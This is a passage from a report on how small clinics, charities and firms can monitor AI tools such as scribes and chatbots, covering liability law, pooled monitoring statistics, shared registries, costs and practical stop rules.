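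It is too early to know whether any of these laws will increase monitoring in small organisations. The EU's duties for deployers haven't started, and Colorado repealed its own before anyone had to comply. When the EU duties begin in December 2027, researchers could compare small firms whose ranking tools are covered with small firms whose older tools are exempt.

### Who pays when an unmonitored tool injures someone?

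Courts have given little guidance on injuries caused by AI tools that nobody monitored. In most places ordinary negligence law applies, so an injured patient would have to show that the clinic, the clinician or the vendor failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. A clinician who signs a note without reading it is an obvious person to sue. It is harder to predict whether a court would expect a five-clinician practice to have audited its AI scribe. If large hospitals and accreditors start to treat monitoring as normal, a clinic that does none will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

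The clearest decision against a deployer came in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a shop whose chatbot still offers an old returns policy could face a similar argument.

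Vendors can face claims too. In July 2024 a US judge let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells recruitment software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent for the employers who used its tools. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

The EU is about to make claims against vendors easier. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. A manufacturer can be liable if the defect comes from its failure to supply a safety update that was within its control. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover a clinic that only uses the software, so a claim that the clinic ignored an available update would still depend on national law.

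Under Colorado's new law, courts in discrimination cases will divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's share, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. This replaces the joint liability in the 2024 Act, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The law also voids contract clauses that make one party cover the other's liability for its own discrimination, so a vendor can no longer use its standard terms to pass that liability to a small customer. Holland & Knight (2026) think this change calls for an immediate review of vendor contracts.

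Dividing fault can leave the injured person with less than the full award. Suppose a rejected tenant wins US$100,000, and the court assigns 70% of the fault to the vendor and 30% to the letting agency. If the vendor has gone out of business, the tenant may collect only US$30,000, unless existing law makes the agency liable for the rest.

Insurance might not cover even the agency's share. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI in general liability policies. A large company can negotiate over such a clause, but a small firm usually buys the standard policy and may not notice the change. Professional malpractice insurance is separate, so a clinic has to check both policies. If the clause applies and the firm has few assets, the injured person may bear most of the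 loss even after winning the case.

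## Can organisations share the work of monitoring?

A small clinic that is legally required to monitor its AI may still have too few patients and no data scientist to do it well. Clinics that use the same tool could combine their cases, and together they might be able to afford a data scientist. Several schemes in US health care share some of this work, and researchers have tried another at two large NHS trusts in Britain. Charities and small firms have very few such schemes. The clinics and charities in the calculations below are invented.

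### What pooled data can and can't detect

Suppose a vendor's update cuts the screening tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80% at twenty small clinics, each of which sees five true cases of the disease a month. One clinic alone would need nearly 14 months to detect the fall, but all twenty would need only three weeks if they pooled their results.

If the tool gets worse at only one clinic, perhaps because that clinic bought a new camera, the pooled sensitivity hardly moves:

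(19 × 90% + 1 × 80%) / 20 = 89.5%

By the same formula, detecting a fall of half a percentage point takes about 22,600 true cases, which the twenty clinics would need nearly 19 years to collect.

| What happens to the tool | One affected clinic tests its own cases | The group tests only its average |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls to 80% at all twenty clinics | Nearly 14 months | 3 weeks |
| Sensitivity falls to 80% at one clinic | Nearly 14 months | Nearly 19 years |
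| Sensitivity falls to 60% at one clinic | 2 months | Over 2 years |

A shared service therefore has to check each clinic's results separately as well as combining them. But if it runs twenty separate tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when every tool is working. To keep that chance near 5%, the service would have to lower the false alarm rate of each test to 0.25%. Each clinic would then need about 139 true cases, which would take more than two years to collect, to detect the fall to 80%.

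The service can do better if it knows what the clinics have in common. If four of them bought the same camera, the service could detect the fall from their combined 20 true cases a month in about three and a half months, provided somebody had recorded which camera each clinic uses. Comparing clinics also helps to find the cause. If one clinic's results fall and the other nineteen stay the same, the vendor's update probably didn't cause it.

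It is less clear what a regulator should do about a tool that fails in one place. According to the FDA's summary of an advisory committee meeting, Thomas Radman asked whether poor results at one site should lead to a full recall. Dr Dreyer, a speaker, suggested that the FDA consider giving responsibilities to the local users who deploy the device, including testing it at their own sites.

### What sharing saves

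The cost of monitoring for each member of a group is

cost per member = S/k + L

where S is the yearly cost of the work the group does once for everybody, k is the number of members and L is the cost of the work each member still has to do itself.

Upkeep takes the manager of the five-clinician clinic 150 hours a year, worth US$7,500. Suppose 100 of those hours go on work that every clinic with the same scribe has to do, such as reading update notices and designing tests, and the other 50 go on checking the clinic's own notes. A shared service might put 400 hours a year into the common work, because it would be more thorough and would have to run the group. At US$50 an hour, the service's annual cost, S, is US$20,000. With twenty members, each clinic pays US$1,000 to the service and spends US$2,500 on its own checks. The total of US$3,500 is less than half of what it spent alone. Sharing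 saves money if the group has more than four members.

A clinic makes that saving only if it would otherwise have done the work. For a clinic that checks nothing today, the US$3,500 is a new expense. The local part, L, also stays the same however many clinics join.

### Who shares what

The table lists the main kinds of scheme in US health care. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry, and ECRI, the medical-device safety nonprofit, collects incident reports. Networks of health centers share staff and technology. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which helped the Joint Commission write its guidance, publishes material free to everyone.

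| Scheme | What members share | Who pays | Who takes part | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR's registry | AI results and radiologists' reports | Imaging facilities, by size | ACR gives no count | No findings in its guides or announcements |
| ECRI's reporting network | Reports of errors and near misses | Free to people who report | ECRI gives no count for AI | A small survey, but no analysis of AI reports |
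| Iowa Primary Care Association | Technology staff, playbooks and lessons from pilots | Federal funding, at least in part | 14 health centers | Time savings in small pilots, but no error rates |
| CHAI | Guidance, templates and checklists | Free to users | 3,000 member organisations in 2025 | Not a monitoring service |

### The radiologists' registry

A registry collects the same data from many sites so that each can compare itself with the others. The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched Assess-AI, its registry for imaging AI, in November 2024. According to ACR (2026), it covers 12 uses, including looking for bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs and broken necks, but it doesn't cover AI scribes.

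According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each facility installs free software that sends the registry the AI tool's result, details of the scan and the patient, and the radiologist's report. The facility removes everything that could identify the patient except the date of the scan. A language model then reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. The registry counts how often the AI tool and the radiologist agree. ACR calls the language model's answers "surrogate ground truth" because the model can misread a report.

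The fee runs from US$1,500 for an organisation with up to five imaging locations and five radiologists to US$12,500 for one with more than 55 of each. Registration is another US$500. The fee schedule doesn't give the period these charges cover. A practice with one location pays as much as a practice with five, while the largest organisations pay less than US$225 a location. But even a one-location practice gets a national comparison, which it could not produce alone, for the price of 30 hours of a manager's time.

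The *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) describes a chart that plots a facility's own rate of agreement between the AI and its radiologists against the national rate for the same tool, with lines marking the national rate's 95% confidence interval. If the AI and radiologists agree on 93% of 50,000 scans nationally, that interval runs from about 92.8% to 93.2%. A small practice with 100 scans would fall outside it about five times in six even if its tool worked exactly as well as everyone else's, because its own rate could easily be anywhere between 88% and 98% by chance. The practice therefore has to work out its own margin of error before deciding whether its result is a cause for concern.

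If disagreements increase, the facility can download the list of cases, match them to its own patients behind its firewall and look for the cause. The registry can't do this because it doesn't know who the patients are.

### Reporting errors to ECRI

ECRI has run a free, confidential service for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972, and in August 2026 it extended the service to AI. According to ECRI's announcement, its staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they find a hazard, they also warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. A physicians' office, which has no legal duty to report device injuries to the FDA, can still report to ECRI.

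This kind of sharing suits rare, strange errors that clinicians happen to notice. If a fault affects one scribe note in 10,000, two hundred small clinics together encounter it 400 times a year, and ECRI receives 40 reports if clinicians report one case in ten. Forty reports are enough to start an investigation, but not to calculate an error rate.

Many people don't know whether they have seen an AI error. ECRI asked 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had come across an incorrect or misleading AI output in the past year. About 31% had, 34% hadn't and 35% weren't sure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Respondents encountered AI scribes more often than any other kind of tool. The sample is small, and people who answer a safety organisation's survey may pay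 more attention to errors than most, so we can't use the 9% to estimate how common such errors are.

### The FDA's contract with ECRI

ECRI is also about to try something closer to a registry. On 18 November 2026 its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. Health Data Management reports that he was looking for US hospitals to help build it, but gives no timetable, contract value or hospital names. He also said that the reporting network had begun to receive reports about AI. In 2025 the FDA had asked for public comments on measuring AI devices in use, and AHA (2025) is the American Hospital Association's reply.

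ECRI (2026) confirmed the contract in a press release on 3 December. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that ECRI will recruit hospitals for an advisory group until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and release public dashboards. If the 12 months start after recruitment ends, the full results can't appear before spring 2028. Yesil calls the project a real-time, nationwide surveillance system, which is much more ambitious than what Schabacker described.

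The value of the contract is still unknown. For comparison, in September the FDA awarded Cognita Imaging US$1.29 million to develop and test a panel of language models that grades AI-written radiology reports, using a million scans (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). That award funds the study of one method, and following many devices across many hospitals could cost far more.

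It is also unclear whether small hospitals will be able to join the advisory group, or who will pay for their staff's time. If only large hospitals join, the dashboards will show only how devices perform there. The contract covers medical devices, so it will probably leave out most AI scribes.

### Health center networks

Community health centers have shared technology for years. Many belong to a Health Center Controlled Network, a federally funded group that helps its members with record systems and data. The Iowa Primary Care Association supports 14 centers in this way. The association's director of technology, Kari Pape Rosentrater, describes in CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026) working with the IT leaders of all 14 on security, policies and the choice of AI tools. She recalls that the centers at first "didn’t even know what questions to ask". Her team turned CHAI's frameworks into playbooks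 that each center could adapt. The playbooks don't prescribe job titles, because one person at a small center may do several jobs.

The network wants to try a tool at one center and then spread what works to the rest. For example, one center is piloting an AI tool that reschedules appointments while others watch. This saves 13 centers from repeating the pilot. But a pilot happens once, and the interview doesn't mention anyone continuing to measure errors at the centers that adopt a tool afterwards.

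Sharing a supplier doesn't necessarily mean sharing the monitoring. OCHIN is a nonprofit that supplies health centers with Epic's record software and a set of AI tools. *Health Center Perspective on AI Implementation* (Lee and Garcia-Lopez, 2026), a presentation, describes how one customer, the Los Angeles LGBT Center, is introducing these tools. The center has more than 800 staff, an AI policy and a committee of managers that meets monthly. It plans to judge its AI scribe by how many clinicians use it, how long they take to finish their notes and what they think of it. None of these measures would reveal that the scribe had begun to drop diagnoses. The presentation doesn't cover what OCHIN checks, so OCHIN may be doing some of the monitoring for all its customers.

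A network whose members all use the same record system would be well placed to share the work of monitoring. It could test each update once and fix a bad note template for all its members in an afternoon. But because the system is shared, a mistake like UW Health's, where staff left a list out of a template, could also reach every member on the same day.

### Guidance and assurance laboratories

According to Healthcare Dive, CHAI and the health centers' national association announced in August 2025 that they would write standards for clinics with few resources, design a training course, certify vendors and survey the centers about their use of AI. Certification could help the most, because a clinic could rely on one assessment of a vendor instead of making its own, provided the assessment covered the version in use.

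By July 2026 CHAI was presenting its governance playbook to New York's health center network. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) lists small compliance teams, staff turnover and weak bargaining power among the centers' difficulties, and advises them to "explore shared-service models with peers". Written guidance costs little to share because many clinics can use the same document, but each clinic still has to take the measurements it recommends.

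Assurance laboratories would also do some of the measuring. In late 2023 Nigam Shah of Stanford and colleagues, some of them from CHAI and the federal government, proposed in the medical journal JAMA a national network of these laboratories. Each would test AI tools on patient data for developers and for hospitals that couldn't test the tools themselves. Critics, including some members of Congress, objected that large health systems and technology companies could end up judging their own products and their competitors'. Results from a teaching hospital might also not apply to a rural clinic's patients. There seems to be no public record of such a laboratory monitoring a tool for small clinics.

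### A trial at two British hospital trusts

The most detailed results from a shared monitoring system come from Britain. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) describe installing the same monitoring software at two large NHS trusts. The system is "federated", meaning that each hospital analyses its own data and sends only summaries to a central dashboard. The researchers ran two commercial AI products on 1,462 old chest X-rays to imitate everyday use. The monitoring software checked for unusual images and for changes in how often the AI reported each abnormality, and tracked how often human readers accepted the AI's findings over ten sessions.

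Acceptance stayed level at the first trust but rose at the second, from about 71% in the first session to about 83% in the tenth, according to the researchers' model. The readers at the first trust were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside for the sessions, while those at the second were junior doctors fitting the sessions around their other duties. The junior doctors may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking it properly. Nobody can tell which without reference answers, but the rise gives the second trust a reason to investigate. Averaging the two trusts together would have made the rise look only about half as large.

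The study also showed that monitoring software itself needs upkeep. The system kept its raw data for 30 days, and the researchers lost the second trust's data because they went to collect it after that. As a result, two of the three kinds of monitoring have results from only one trust. Luis and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the software, conclude that federated monitoring is feasible. But they tested it on past images and left its costs and staffing to future research, so it's too early to know whether a small hospital could run it.

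Britain's medicines regulator also accepts reports about AI devices through its Yellow Card scheme, which works much like ECRI's network.

### Charities and small firms

Charities and small firms appear to have no registry for the AI tools they use, and no reporting network with its own investigators. The AI Incident Database takes cases from any sector, but it depends on somebody making the failure public. The nearest model is in computer security, where organisations in the same field warn each other about attacks through information sharing and analysis centers. American nonprofits have one, but it deals with hackers rather than chatbots that give bad advice.

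Charities might gain more from pooling than clinics would, because each has so few cases. The legal-aid charity with 40 translated letters a month would need nearly ten months to collect the 390 letters it takes to notice that serious mistranslations had doubled. If 30 such charities used the same tool and each checked 13 letters, the group would have 390 within a month. A caseworker can check 13 letters in an afternoon. The group would need to record the language of each letter, since a fault that affected only Somali would be hidden by the average, as the one failing clinic was.

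An existing membership body, such as a national association of legal-aid charities, could collect the results in a spreadsheet. Small firms would find it harder to share results because, for example, two competing bookkeeping firms in the same town may not want each other to know that their assistants make mistakes.

### Privacy and incompatible records

Sharing patients' records puts their privacy at risk, but there are several ways to avoid this. ACR's members remove identifying details before sharing records. Federated systems leave the records where they are, and *Boston Children's, U of Utah land up to $42M for medical AI* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a federal agency will pay up to US$42 million for an AI research platform that also leaves records in place. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes regular retesting that doesn't show the manufacturer's code to the hospital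 or the patients' data to the manufacturer.

Small organisations may not need anything so elaborate. The calculation for the twenty clinics uses only the number of true cases at each clinic and the number the tool missed. Clinics with scribes could share the number of notes they checked and the number with errors. These counts don't name patients, although a very small clinic should be careful about reporting a single case of a rare disease.

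Two numbers are useful only if everyone counts the same way, since the failure rate that Fox and colleagues found for scribes depended heavily on the reviewing standard. Every clinic's reviewer could grade the same 30 notes once a year, so that the group can see which reviewers are stricter. ACR avoids the problem by having one system read every facility's reports.

### Free riding and capture

Each clinic has a reason to let the others do the monitoring. If one of the twenty stops sending data, the rest need 22 days instead of 21 to detect an update that is bad at every clinic, so the clinic that left hardly harms anyone and still gets the warning. If they all stop sending data for this reason, each will again need 14 months to detect such an update on its own.

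A monitoring group can reserve some benefits for its members. Anyone can hear a warning about a bad update, but only a facility that pays ACR and sends its data can see how its tool compares with the rest. The alternative is to pay for the warnings with public money, as the FDA is doing with ECRI.

Large members can dominate a group's average. If five hospitals send 5,000 scans each and twenty small practices send 100 each, the small practices supply about 7% of the data, and the "national" rate is mostly the big hospitals' rate. To address this, ACR lets facilities compare themselves with others of a similar type, in a similar region, or in a similarly urban or rural place. A group could also count every member equally, but the average would be noisier.

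Vendors can gain influence too because, unlike small organisations, they have staff to spare for committees. In one small-scale example, the company that installs the Los Angeles LGBT Center's Microsoft software facilitates the center's AI committee meetings. The company may be very helpful, but it has little reason to suggest using less Microsoft software. A group that buys or assesses tools can limit this influence by publishing who funds it and keeping vendors out of decisions about their own products.

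### When the grant ends

The United States has tried a large shared service for small medical practices. The 2009 law that paid doctors to adopt electronic records also set up 62 regional extension centers, with more than US$600 million in federal grants, to help small practices, health centers and rural hospitals install the software and use it well. The extension centers signed up more primary care providers than the 100,000 the government had hoped for. The government meant the grants as start-up money and expected the centers to find other income. When the grants ran out in the mid-2010s, some centers survived by selling advice or winning other government contracts, and others stopped the work. Practices that had received heavily subsidised help had to pay for it or manage without it.

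Losing a monitoring service would do more damage than losing a center that helped practices install record systems, because those practices still had their systems after the center closed. If a monitoring service closes, the checks stop that day, but the AI tools keep running. Clinics that relied on the service might have no one left who knows how to do the checks.

The risk is realistic because the health center networks depend on federal money, and ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care* (2026) ranks federal funding cuts fourth among the year's ten main patient safety concerns. Suppose a grant covers half the cost of the service for the twenty clinics, so that each pays US$500 a year. When the grant ends, the fee doubles to US$1,000. If eight clinics leave, the other twelve have to pay about US$1,670 each. That is still much less than the US$5,000 of work the service saves a clinic that takes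 monitoring seriously, so those clinics ought to stay. The eight that leave will probably be clinics that weren't checking anything before the grant.

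## What can an organisation do with almost no monitoring budget?

An organisation with almost no money or staff time for monitoring can still choose which AI tools it uses and what it uses them for. It can adopt a tool, adopt it with limits, wait or decline. The evidence for that choice comes mostly from US academic health systems and English general practices. The practice, charity and firm in the worked examples are invented.

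### Counting upkeep before buying

Suppose a primary care practice with eight clinicians is considering an AI scribe. Each clinician has 32 scheduled patient hours a week for 46 weeks a year, and together they write 32,000 notes a year.

Vaid, Weldon and colleagues (2026) put the price of commercial scribes at US$99 to more than US$600 per physician a month in *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*. Berta, which was built in-house, cost Alberta's public health system less than US$30 per physician a month to run, but that excludes staff, and the core software took about 13 person-months of engineering. A small practice will almost certainly have to buy a commercial scribe.

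*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues) compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five US academic health systems. Those with a scribe spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled patient care, or 25.0 fewer in primary care. Each also brought in about US$167 more a month at Medicare rates. At four of the five systems, clinicians had chosen to have a scribe, so reluctant colleagues might gain less.

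For this practice, those savings come to 3.4 or 6.4 hours per clinician a month. The table uses a value of US$120 for a clinician's hour and the upkeep cost of the yearly routine described below.

| Per clinician a month | Cheapest scribe | Mid-priced scribe | Expensive scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | US$99 | US$300 | US$600 |
| Upkeep | US$60 | US$60 | US$60 |
| Extra revenue | US$167 | US$167 | US$167 |
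| Revenue minus costs | +US$8 | −US$193 | −US$493 |
| Saved time needed to cover the gap | None | 1.6 hours | 4.1 hours |

The cheapest scribe barely pays for itself in revenue, earning US$8 per clinician a month after upkeep. If the practice left out upkeep, that figure would appear to be US$68. The average time saving would justify the mid-priced scribe, but only the larger primary care saving would justify the expensive one. The extra visits use roughly 40 minutes of the saved time each month, so the practice shouldn't count those minutes again as a benefit.

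Across the practice, the average saving is 329 hours a year, or 262 after subtracting 67 hours of upkeep. Waiting six months would therefore give up about 130 hours. That could be worthwhile if better information is coming, and NHS England has promised further guidance during 2026 and 2027, including help with evaluating and monitoring scribes.

### Ranking uses by harm and visibility

Before comparing products, an organisation can rank its possible uses of AI by how much harm an unnoticed error would do and how easily the user could spot one. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* applies a similar principle, that "errors must be easily detectable, and their impact must be containable". The table ranks five common uses this way, with a suggested choice for an organisation with little time to check.

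| Use | Harm from an unnoticed error | Can the user see the error? | Suggested choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a newsletter | Embarrassment and a correction | Usually, because the author knows the facts | Adopt |
| Answering customers' questions about orders | A wrong refund or a lost customer | Sometimes, but often only later | Adopt with limits on what it can promise or pay |
| Drafting clinical notes | A wrong dose or a missed diagnosis | Often, if the clinician reads the draft the same day | Adopt with limits and a monthly sample |
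| Ranking housing applicants | A family misses out on a home | Rarely, because staff seldom look at people ranked low | Wait until somebody independent has tested it |
| Advising people in crisis | Injury or death | Hardly ever, because the person may be in no state to judge | Decline |

These placements are judgements that depend on who uses the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong AI suggestions roughly halved very experienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms and cut inexperienced readers' accuracy from 80% to 20%. A practice might reasonably let a senior clinician use a tool that it withholds from a trainee.

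Some errors also look right to a careful reader. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* gives the example of a draft that recommends a six-month review for a glaucoma patient who needs one after three months. Six months is a normal interval, so it doesn't look odd.

People don't always check AI outputs, even when they could. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for documentation at least once a week. On average, these users said they checked 70% of its outputs line by line, although 64% of the users had come across a clinically relevant error. Those who trusted the AI more tended to check less.

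Trujillo and Ochoa-Ruiz advise rural and community providers to start with administrative uses. This is a sensible default, but administrative errors can still affect patients. The scheduling tool that double-booked some patients was administrative. Their list of administrative uses also includes sorting patients' messages, where a mistake could delay the reply to an urgent one.

An organisation can sometimes make AI safer to use by changing who interacts with it. Kanter and Fine (2023), in *Is your nonprofit thinking about using ChatGPT?*, describe how the Trevor Project, a charity with a crisis helpline, uses a chatbot to train its volunteers. The chatbot never talks to people seeking help, so a bad answer spoils a training exercise rather than misleading someone in danger.

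### A year in an eight-clinician practice

The practice decides to adopt the cheapest scribe, with limits. It makes its manager the owner of the tool and asks one clinician to decide clinical questions. MGMA, an association for US medical practices, similarly recommends joint ownership by a clinical and an operational leader.

The manager begins by listing the AI tools already in use. Many practices started using an AI scribe because one physician tried it and told a partner, according to Physicians Practice's *9 ways to keep your AI scribe out of trouble* (2026). The manager therefore asks everyone which tools they use, since free ones won't appear in the invoices.

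Two clinicians try the scribe for a month before the others start. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* allows pilots of up to four months, provided nobody uses them to get round the safety requirements. During the pilot, the manager and a clinician act out and record ten invented consultations. After each update, they replay the recordings to the scribe and compare its drafts with notes they know to be correct.

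Once a month, on a day the manager picks at random, the clinicians together grade 60 of their own drafts. They use four questions from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* to check whether each draft misreported something from the visit, left something out, invented something or showed bias. They rate each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do, and the practice counts a 4 or 5 as serious. Physicians in that study took a median of 38 seconds to enter their answers. But they graded a median of only 11 drafts each when asked for 20, despite reminders, so the practice needs to set aside time for grading.

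Clinicians who have forgotten that a patient mentioned a symptom won't notice that an AI scribe has left it out of the draft note. To catch such omissions, a colleague can compare five signed notes a month with recordings of the visits. The practice has to check before buying a scribe that it records visits. One Care's *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) in General Practice* (2025), a toolkit based on a pilot in 51 English practices, lists four scribes, three of which transcribe speech live without recording it.

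Staff can keep an incident log of any problems they notice. The manager can review it weekly for 12 weeks and then fortnightly, which is roughly what One Care advises.

The last part of the routine is a written stop rule. The practice will pause the scribe if

- eight or more of the 60 drafts in a month contain a serious error,
- a serious error in a signed note affects a patient's care, or
- the clinicians miss the monthly sample twice in a row.

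The last condition stops the practice from using the scribe once staff have given up checking it. Either the manager or the lead clinician can order the pause alone.

| Part of the routine | Manager's hours | Clinicians' hours | How the time is spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | 12 | 0 | An hour a month on vendor notices and results |
| List of tools | 7 | 0 | An afternoon at first, then an hour in each later quarter |
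| Monthly sample | 0 | 24 | An hour grading drafts and an hour checking signed notes |
| Incident log | 8 | 2 | Fifteen minutes per review, plus making entries |
| Check after each update | 4 | 7 | Recording the ten consultations, then three checks |
| Written stop rule | 2 | 1 | Writing it and trying an afternoon without the scribe |
| Total | 33 | 34 | 67 hours |

At US$50 an hour for the manager and US$120 for a clinician, the routine costs US$5,730, or about US$60 per clinician a month. It would cost less in later years because the list, the recordings and the stop rule would already exist.

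The hours are invented, but the routine meets the minimum in IHI's *AI Monitoring*: health systems should monitor at set intervals, specify what they will measure and decide which results will trigger a formal re-evaluation. A practice with only 25 hours to spare could keep the owner, the log and the stop rule. It would learn only about errors that somebody happened to notice, so it should limit the scribe to simpler visits.

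The vendor may also report the share of words that clinicians change in each draft, which can serve as a free warning sign. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the median was 9%, and clinicians left 15% of drafts unchanged. If that 15% share rises, the scribe may have improved or clinicians may have stopped reading the drafts. The practice needs its own sample to tell which, and NHS England advises organisations to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

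### What 60 clean notes can and can't show

By the end of the year, colleagues have checked 60 signed notes against recordings. Suppose they found no serious error. If a share p of all notes contains one, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen notes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

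Colleagues found no serious errors in 60 signed notes, so the practice can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its signed notes contain one. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of notes checked. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. One serious error would have raised the limit to about 7.7%.

A 5% limit still allows for a lot of harm, since 5% of the year's 32,000 notes is 1,600. To lower the limit to 1%, colleagues would have to check 300 notes and find nothing serious, which would take 60 hours at 12 minutes a note. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean notes and 600 hours, more than twice the time the scribe saves after upkeep.

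*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the same rule for medical trials, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the practice's reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, the true limit is 10%. If the vendor changed the model in November, most of the 60 notes came from the old model.

A clean sample can also hide a problem that affects one group of patients. If six of the 60 visits involved an interpreter, six clean notes rule out only an error rate above 39% for such visits. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. In one consultation, the interpreter left out a patient's statement about not hearing well. A colleague who doesn't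 speak the patient's language couldn't catch that from the recording. The practice could exclude interpreted visits until a bilingual colleague has checked a separate sample.

The 60 drafts that clinicians grade each month need a different interpretation because nobody has corrected them yet. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a 5.3% rate of serious errors. At that rate, the practice should expect about three in every 60 drafts, and would find none only about 4% of the time. Several months without any would suggest either that the scribe is unusually good or that clinicians have stopped looking for errors.

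This is also why the stop rule's limit is eight. If the true rate stayed at 5.3%, a month's sample would reach eight 1.4% of the time, so the practice would have about a 15% chance of a false alarm in a year. If the rate doubled, a month's sample would reach eight about 30% of the time, and the practice would have a two-in-three chance of pausing the scribe within three months. Clinicians differ in what they call serious, so the practice should adjust the limit using its first few months' results.

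### Five options and an exit plan

Wang and Wang propose five options for hospitals with few resources: pilot, scale, modify, share and stop. A hospital pilots a tool to measure how much work it creates. It scales the tool up if the tool relieves a real constraint and monitoring can grow with use. It modifies the tool if monitoring finds a fixable fault and staff have time to fix it. It shares hosting, monitoring or support with other hospitals through a regional service if everyone agrees who pays and who is accountable. It considers stopping if few people use the tool, another system does the same job, a risk remains unresolved, the vendor withdraws or upkeep costs more than the tool is worth.

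Nobody has tested whether hospitals that use these options make better decisions. Wang and Wang call them proposals for local testing and give no thresholds. The options also start with a pilot, so a small organisation should first consider waiting or declining.

Stopping is realistic only if the organisation has planned for it. Wang and Wang list five things to settle in advance, and the practice could settle them as follows.

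- **Export formats:** The practice can take its notes and templates with it in a form that other software can read.
- **Termination rights:** The contract lets it leave when its stop rule says so.
- **Record retention:** It knows which recordings and transcripts it has to keep, for how long, and who will delete the rest.
- **Fallback:** Clinicians can still type their notes, and have tried it for an afternoon.
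- **Transition budget:** It has set aside time for the change.

If the practice needed two months to replace the scribe, its clinicians would lose about 55 hours, worth about US$6,600, assuming the scribe had been saving them the average amount of time. Unless the practice had planned for that loss, the manager might hesitate to pause a scribe that had clearly become worse.

### A charity's chatbot and a firm's customer-service agent

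A charity's public chatbot needs stricter limits than a scribe because no employee reads its answers before the public does. A housing charity whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours and benefits could have it hand the conversation to a person when someone mentions violence, suicide or losing their home that night, or give them an emergency number if the office is closed.

Each month, and after every update, the chatbot's owner could ask it 20 fixed questions, including several written as if by someone in danger. The owner could also read 60 random conversations and every conversation that mentions danger. This might take three hours a month. The rule for turning the chatbot off should be stricter than the practice's, so that one harmful answer to a person in danger is enough. Kanter and Fine also want people in charge of the bots at all times.

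A small firm's customer-service agent may be able to act as well as answer. Suppose an online shop lets its agent issue refunds. The owner could cap them at US$50 each and ten a day, and check the total every week. Whatever goes wrong with the agent, the most it could wrongly refund before the owner looked would be

US$50 × 10 × 7 = US$3,500

The cap works even when nobody is watching, as long as the payment system enforces it and the agent can't change it. But it doesn't stop the agent from showing one customer another customer's address, so the shop should give the agent access only to the current customer's order. The owner could then spend an hour a month reading conversations, starting with those that involve complaints or refunds.

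### Do the published guides work?

Small practices can choose from many guides. The AMA, the largest US physicians' association, publishes an eight-step toolkit for health systems and practices, and One Care's toolkit includes a draft AI policy. Both could save a manager many hours of writing.

No published study seems to compare organisations that follow one of these guides with similar ones that don't. One Care suggests surveying staff before and after adoption about their stress, administrative work and how much eye contact they make with patients. The answers would help a practice decide whether the scribe was worth its price, but wouldn't show whether its notes had become less accurate. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* examined safety in a single medical group, but relied on clinicians to audit their own notes.

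Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, 13 of which deal with scribes directly. In those 13, the clinician's review is the central safeguard. But Atiku found that official guidance leaves open what counts as a reasonable check, and called for clinicians to have protected time for checking. The study did not test whether guidance makes notes more accurate.

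A practice may still have a legal reason to follow a guide. Palmieri and colleagues explain that US courts partly rely on guidance from reputable organisations when judging whether doctors and hospitals took reasonable care, and may also consider limited resources. With a year of samples and log entries, a practice could at least show what it had done with the time it had.

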